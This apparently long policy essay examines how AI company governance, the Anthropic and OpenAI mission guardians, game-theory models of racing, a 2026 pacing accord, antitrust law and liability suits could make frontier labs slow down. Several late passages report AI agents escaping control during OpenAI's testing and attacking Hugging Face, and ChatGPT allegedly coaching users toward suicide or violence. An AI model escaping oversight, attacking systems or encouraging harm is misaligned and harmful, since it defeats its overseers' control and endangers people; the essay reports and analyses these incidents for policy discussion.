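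The attorneys general can intervene if the guardians neglect the mission, and such officials sometimes do. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey from selling the company. But deciding whether a model needs two more months of testing is harder to oversee than a public sale, because it takes inside knowledge and technical skill. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom Fried and Reiter cite, has warned that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police non-profits properly.

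Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, but did not decide whether the new structure protects the mission. For now, the two attorneys general are the only outsiders with a clear power to enforce it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's structure grew out of its start as a charity, whereas Anthropic's founders could choose theirs freely. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the company wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit when the effects of a decision would "reach far beyond Anthropic."

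The trustees do not run the company. They hold a single share, called Class T, which earns nothing but lets them elect and remove some of the directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, although a majority of the board normally can. Anthropic rewrote the terms when it prepared to sell shares to the public, so older descriptions are out of date:

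| | Before the listing | In the 2026 prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the Trust elects | Four of seven | Three of seven by itself, and a fourth with the consent of a board committee |
| How the others get their seats | Holders of common shares elect two and certain investors elect one | Shareholders elect three, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| Who can overrule the Trust | A large majority of stockholders, of unpublished size | The founders and employees together |

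The Trust still officially elects a majority of the board. The fourth seat matters because it can break a tie, and Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee whose consent the Trust needs. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust and has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

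The founders' votes come from another special share, Class F. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. So any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders, even though the seven together own about a tenth of the company.

How the Trust can be ended is less clear. The lawyers who designed it wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch for investors. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such provision in the company's charter shortly before the listing and concluded that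 it must be in the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The prospectus also creates a class of shares that lets employees vote on a few matters.

Suppose the founders want to release a model and the Trust wants to wait. The Trust's three directors vote for delay and the founders' three vote for release, so the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the company releases the model, and the Trust cannot replace the director without the committee's consent. If the director sides with the Trust, the board can order the delay, but the founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trustees. The Trust can block outside investors, but it can defeat the founders only if the seventh director agrees with it and the employees do not side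 with the founders.

That may be deliberate. Anthropic described the founders in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," and they may well be more worried about AI than any trustee. But the arrangement then depends on their judgment, which a guardian is supposed to check. If most of them leave and the Class F share ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder, and thezvi expects the Trust to run the company.

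The choice of trustees therefore matters. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, but he left. In January 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Anthropic later announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, had joined them. All four are experienced and independent, but none is an AI researcher, and thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

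### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company raised $81.3 billion. Public investors can now react within minutes to news of a delay. In most companies, a falling share price leads shareholders to replace directors, or attracts a buyer who will. Anthropic's special shares make both very difficult.

Each founder still holds between 241 and 245 million shares, including some options. If a safety delay took 5% off the listing price, their combined stake of about $150 billion would lose about $7.5 billion on paper. They have pledged to give 80% of their wealth to charity, so the loss to them personally would be nearer $1.5 billion, and the rest would come out of what they could give away. The trustees would lose nothing, which is the main argument for having them even if the founders are sincere.

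Employees are in a similar position, and the company needs them more than it needs any single investor. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, calls staff with shares "superstakeholders" and argues they will care more about profit than the mission. OpenAI's crisis fits that description. Anthropic's staff may be different, since many joined because of its concern for safety. More than 1,200 employees across the industry also signed the summer's petition about competitive pressure. A listing can make employees more or less willing to object to a dangerous release, since those who have sold enough shares to be secure are freer to speak up, while those still waiting to sell have a reason to keep the price up.

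In a draft prospectus quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests." Such warnings are routine and do not show that the company will sacrifice those interests, but they make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they were misled.

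OpenAI has not yet gone public. Fried told Gioino that if investors dislike the Foundation's powers, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and employees pressure them to give in. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted. They find only three companies that had both profit-seeking investors and guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

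When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. The board was responsible for protecting the social mission and brand of Ben & Jerry's, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. In July 2021 the independent directors decided to end sales in the West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank, so the directors' decision left the sales they opposed more secure than before. A new owner has since imposed term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned.

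Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed their investors' stakes, Altman stayed, and Sutskever, Murati and other researchers known for caution eventually left. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who answer to no one endanger their own cause, and that a kill switch like Anthropic's makes them behave more reasonably.

Three cases cannot support a general rule, particularly when one involves an ice cream company and another has not yet had a public crisis. The harm is also hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same days. Its chief executive announced in September 2022 that he would retire, but he had also failed to buy the drug maker GSK's health products business. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration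 connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Public failures are also easier to count than private successes. For two decades the Ben & Jerry's board settled its conflicts with Unilever in private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to a plan to close the company's factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever then kept the factory open. If that account is right, guardians prevailed over an owner at least once with little public notice.

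The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both lost because somebody else controlled something they needed. Unilever appointed the Ben & Jerry's chief executive and could hand over the brand's rights in Israel, and Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff new jobs. The boards' mistake may have been to act as if legal authority were enough, and a kill switch would have weakened them further. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would be safer today if it had never had a board meant to guard its mission, since an ordinary board would probably not have challenged Altman.

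Companies in other industries that are controlled by foundations or trusts are a limited guide to whether a legal structure can make an AI company put safety above profit. Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk have both done well for a long time under such control, but their controlling owners want income for a school or for medical research, so they seldom need to choose between profit and mission. The clothing company Patagonia and the German engineering group Bosch avoid the conflict by having no outside investors, which is hardly possible for an AI company that must buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

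### Money, partners and founders

Tallarita is doubtful mainly because AI companies need money. He wrote in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company must keep raising large sums. An investor who can't vote can still refuse to invest again. According to Fried and Reiter's summary, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025), by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, identifies several groups with this kind of leverage. Venture capitalists invest in stages and can attach conditions to the next stage. Large technology companies supply what a start-up needs and may put their own interests above safety. A founder who is hard to replace can resist any plan to put safety first.

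If Weiss is right, a start-up that wants a strong guardian needs more than a good charter. It also needs enough cash to survive a dispute with its investors, more than one supplier of computing power, and less dependence on any one founder. Anthropic has gone some way toward meeting the conditions on cash and suppliers. It has more cash than its commitments for the next year require, and it rents computing power from several companies. Its strategic partners get shares without general voting rights, which answers an earlier worry that Amazon and Google could together overturn the Trust. But Google is still both a supplier and a competitor, and Microsoft did not need votes to defeat OpenAI's board. Anthropic has also given its founders a voting majority, which is the opposite of what Weiss's diagnosis implies it should do.

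Defenders of the Trust reply that it should work without confrontation. Directors who know that trustees chose them and could replace them may give safety more weight without being ordered to. Anthropic's chief lawyer in 2023, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted on the design, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic, although stability was a key aim of the design.

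Fried and Reiter add that investors would probably leave the kill switch alone if the danger to humanity were real, because they too would be at risk and would fear public anger. This is plausible when the danger is obvious, but when the evidence is ambiguous and delay is expensive, investors can sincerely believe that the guardians are overreacting. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors AI companies, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus makes it clearer that the Trust can resist ordinary stockholders, but not that it can resist the founders.

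### Has a guardian ever held back an AI product?

There is no public case of a guardian delaying an AI product against investors' wishes and prevailing. The nearest examples each lack something:

| Case | Who decided | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's non-profit board | No product was at issue, and the board lost |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | No sign that the safety committee overruled anyone |
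| Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026 | Anthropic's management | No sign that investors objected, and the shares rose |

The Trust's known actions are appointments. For example, it put Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board. It has not always used this power in full. When loops described the board in October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. There is also no public record of the Trust objecting in February, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

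A guardian may still have had some influence. Managers who expect a veto may never propose a release, and a committee that asks for another month of tests has no reason to announce it. OpenAI and Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing how often their guardians asked for a delay and what happened next. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

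A guardian that passed that test would still control only one company. Fried and Reiter argue that competitors without guardians would rush to take any business that company gave up, so guardians at one or two companies are unlikely to do society much good. The company's best employees might also leave to do the work elsewhere, as OpenAI's threatened to do. A guardian is therefore more likely to win an argument for delay when rivals have to wait too.

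## Can competing companies agree to slow down together?

A company willing to delay a model still has to guess what its rivals will do. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The table uses invented numbers to show one company's profit in each case. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both slowed down. Promising to slow down would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. An agreement holds only if somebody can impose a penalty greater than 1 on a company that races.

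Now suppose that if either company races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. Every figure falls by 40% except the one for mutual restraint:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0.6 |
| Race | 2.4 | 1.2 |

This is an assurance game. Each company does best by slowing down if its rival slows down, and by racing if its rival races. Each will keep its promise without the threat of a penalty, as long as it believes the other will too. With these numbers, slowing down is the better choice if a company thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

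In an assurance game, inspectors who can show each company that the other has slowed down may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma they are not, because a company that knows its rival has slowed down still gains by racing. With these profits, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of disaster passes 25%. If one executive puts that chance at 5% and another at 40%, they disagree about which game they are in, and the cautious one cannot rely on the other to slow down, however good the inspections are.

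Axios describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's public position better fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others do. In June 2026, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner" (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). But this statement commits Anthropic to little as long as nobody can meet the condition.

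### When restraint can hold without a government

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when companies that care only about profit would slow down by themselves. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate slower than the companies' top speed. No disaster can happen while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. Each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

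Suppose the threshold rises at half of the companies' top speed. Developing at full speed adds 50 percentage points a year to the growth of a company's own profit and takes 40 points off its rival's. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both companies race, and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. If the risk above the threshold is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three cases:

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Stable outcomes |
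|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 25% | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 25% | Both keep pace with safety |

At low risk, the companies have nothing to gain from a deal, because the extra 5 points of growth are worth more to them than the profits they put at risk. This can still be terrible for everyone else. A yearly risk of 4% adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, and both companies in the example would accept it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted harm to others.

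At a yearly risk of 10%, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, each company is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both hold back, but only 6.7 times if both race. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 25 percentage points of growth to avoid a 10% risk. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, as in the assurance game. Restraint can hold if each company expects the other to race forever once either one starts racing.

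Above 25%, a company slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. While the rival remains behind, the slowdown keeps both companies out of danger, which is worth more to the leader than the 25 points of growth it gives up.

The faster safety improves, the less a company loses by holding back. If the threshold rises at 80% of top speed, the two cutoffs fall from 5% and 25% to 2% and 10%. But if AI is already far above the threshold, the leader may lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

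In this model, the leader also has to let its rival catch up before the two settle at the same pace. Amodei is more optimistic and writes that coordinated pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that limited everyone's speed equally could preserve the leader's advantage, but a company in second place would then have less reason to sign it.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

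Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know for months that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to the model. A company that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterward. At a yearly risk of 6%, restraint in the example holds only if new capabilities become visible within about six months. At 10%, it holds with a delay of up to about 2.4 years, because the race that follows discovery would be worse for both companies.

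Companies that want to slow down can benefit from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could report it. Their model assumes, however, that both companies know the risk and can see the threshold beyond which more capability is unsafe. In practice nobody can measure that threshold, and a company that wants to go faster can sincerely argue that it is higher than its rivals think.

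### A petition and a three-step plan

The petition on competitive pressure, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By September it had 1,386. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This is evidence of wide support for developing the tools, but much weaker evidence of who would be willing to use them.

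Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. By 2026 they had become what he called a "gold mine" for such research. AI had also begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

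1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** The companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
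3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators could make a slowdown visible, but only the agreements in the second and third steps would limit speed.

Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model can protect the public from misuse. But if research continues at full speed, withholding models also widens the gap between what a company has and what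 its rivals can see, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

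### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control, which each company is supposed to put in place:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use, and that prevent them from hacking other systems.
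- **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common auditor or choose a single method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

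Two months later, most of the work was still ahead. Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and announced these dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
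| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have a board committee review compliance |

Anthropic has already hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. None of the accord's dates concerns the speed of development. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was its own decision, and no rival had to match it.

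### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies his model of three racing companies to the accord and concludes that it would not slow them down, because each company would still gain as much as before from arriving early. In his main scenario, the companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If the audits led every company to spend 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also raise capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, leaving none for customers. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

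That would still be a large benefit. Gan doesn't model how well auditors detect problems, so the accord could do better or worse. The comparison mainly shows that checking a company's safety controls and limiting its speed are different policies, and the accord includes only the checks.

The auditors could help with a later speed limit if they learned how to measure a company's progress. But Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. Rivals may therefore learn nothing about each other's internal AI models, even though having that information makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

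Gan finds one alternative to a common speed limit, which is for every company to immediately publish all its findings about how to make AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, so each would slow down to the pace the limit would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep their most valuable findings secret, and anything they did publish would also help foreign rivals.

### What US antitrust law allows

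Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot argue that the agreement was justified. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

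The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares several designs, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses the sharing of safety information:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | Little | There is no agreement |
| Companies share technical information about threats | Low | US agencies accepted similar sharing about cyberattacks in 2014 |
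| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | The contracts are separate, but one company's failed test stops another's work |
| Companies sign a pact to pause | High | A court could treat it as a limit on output |
| A law orders every company to pause | Little | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Companies need clear commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating to trust a pact. Those features would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defense. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A company that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused.

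Some lawyers see less antitrust risk. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about a slowdown, when they could have described joint work on safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting but protects pacing only partially, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

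A different risk with common standards is that companies may agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed to do no more than the law required. An AI accord that set a minimum level of safety could similarly remove the reason to compete on safety.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them for allegedly agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers claim that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence includes the July petition and the chief executives' public replies to Amodei. Those replies clearly show support for an idea,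 but it is less clear that they show an agreement.

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any company with a specific concern. The department can also review a proposed arrangement in advance. That could reassure companies that want to share safety information, but it might not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI.

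### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section also describes a price-fixing cartel, in which two companies earn more together by keeping prices high than by competing, but each is tempted to cheat. Companies in a cartel gain at their customers' expense, while those in a genuine safety agreement gain by avoiding a disaster. Because the payoffs look the same from outside, regulators have good reason to be suspicious when leading companies offer to stop competing.

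The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create such a cartel, because large companies can afford evaluators and regulation while new ones cannot. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using safety as a pretext.

This objection applies most strongly to an agreement that covers every company and locks in their current positions, and less to one that limits only the most capable models, leaves prices alone, and lets smaller companies catch up. Gan also distinguishes agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Customers would still be worse off in one way, because they would have to wait longer for better models.

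The American Conservative also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Accenture's contract averages $200 million a year, which gives it a reason not to upset its client. These are good reasons to let someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluators, though neither fact shows that an evaluator has hidden anything.

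### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to letting the companies police themselves and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He adds in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors work because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR has no such power behind it.

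He is right if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that is caught racing but not penalized still gains. In an assurance game, evaluators without legal powers might be enough if rivals could see their findings. Amodei doesn't want to rely on voluntary restraint either. He calls on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and he describes regulation covering all the US ones as the most effective way to pace AI, since it also binds those unwilling to cooperate.

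### The danger of falling behind China

US companies and officials also fear that a slowdown would give China the lead, Axios reports. If US companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the average US lead of seven months would shrink to about one. An agreement among American companies could therefore last only a limited time before they had to choose between safety and their lead.

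The calculation probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American research and models and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. A delay of a few months before a dangerous step would also use up much less of the gap than halving the speed of development.

A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. Some experts Nolan cites propose an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with mutual limits and verification. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In that case, each country would have a reason to hold back if it believed that a disaster would hurt both and that the other would hold back too. But Trump spoke of AI as a contest that one side wins, and the *Global Times* treated the call for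 restraint as a move in that contest.

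## Can law make safety pay?

A law can bind companies that would never sign an agreement to slow down. It can also make hurrying less profitable, for example by requiring a company to compensate the people it harms or to get approval before it sells a model.

### The lesson of tobacco and asbestos

Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that history gives little reason to trust companies with a risky new technology unless outside rules constrain them. He points to tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline, opioids and the very long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS.

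Strine argues that shareholders can profit from a company that does harm, because companies pay out profits long before anyone adds up the damage. He rejects as nonsense the common theory in corporate law that shareholders have good reason to avoid harm because they profit only after the company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from a harmful product for 20 years and pays all of it to shareholders. If victims then win $30 billion in court but the company has only $5 billion left, the shareholders lose that $5 billion and keep the $20 billion.

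Strine compares such markets to a badly refereed soccer game, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive. If he is right, a careful company needs well-enforced rules as much as the public does.

His examples are all industries that went wrong, so they can't show how often companies behave well without being forced to. They do show that laws can take decades to follow a warning. Doctors warned about lead in gasoline in the 1920s, but the United States did not completely ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

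### Making companies pay for harm

In the earlier example of a company without rivals, the company gained 100 by releasing early. If courts made it pay for the full expected harm of 150 instead of 20, it would lose 50 by releasing early, so it would wait. No official would have to decide how much testing is enough, because the company would have its own reason to work that out.

Under a negligence rule, victims must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Strine would start with strict liability, because someone injured by an AI system can hardly prove what went wrong inside it. Later, companies might be able to defend themselves with reliable evidence that their system was safe.

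Amodei prefers a liability rule based on fault, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He adds that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. A negligence rule rewards careful companies, but it may be weak in a race to the bottom, because courts often look at normal industry practice when deciding what is reasonable, and that practice gets worse in such a race.

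Neither rule works well for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. To address this, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident shows that a company also risked a much larger one.

For example, suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a flaw that has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of causing a minor accident with $10 million of damage. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss from the disaster is just $10 million. If the company knows that a court would add $9.9 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, its expected loss rises by $990 million (0.1 × $9.9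 billion), which makes up the difference.

Weil's proposal works only if dangerous models tend to cause small accidents before large ones. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts' estimates differ enormously. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they are 990 times as large. However, the Court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have occurred. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop.

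### The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleged, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

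California claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

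California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. But judges have sometimes counted every misled customer as a separate violation, which could bring the total into the billions.

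The other remedies may matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Companies have less reason to hurry if they expect to lose whatever they gain by it. But it would be hard to calculate how much profit came from a carelessly run test.

The Associated Press reports that OpenAI also faces suits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on users. The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the chatbot. Families, including Adam Raine's parents, have sued the company too.

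In one of the first lawsuits brought by a family, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. Because a settlement sets no precedent, other companies still have to guess how much a similar death would cost them. In October a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

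### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. But paying for accidents also gives the insurer a reason to prevent them.
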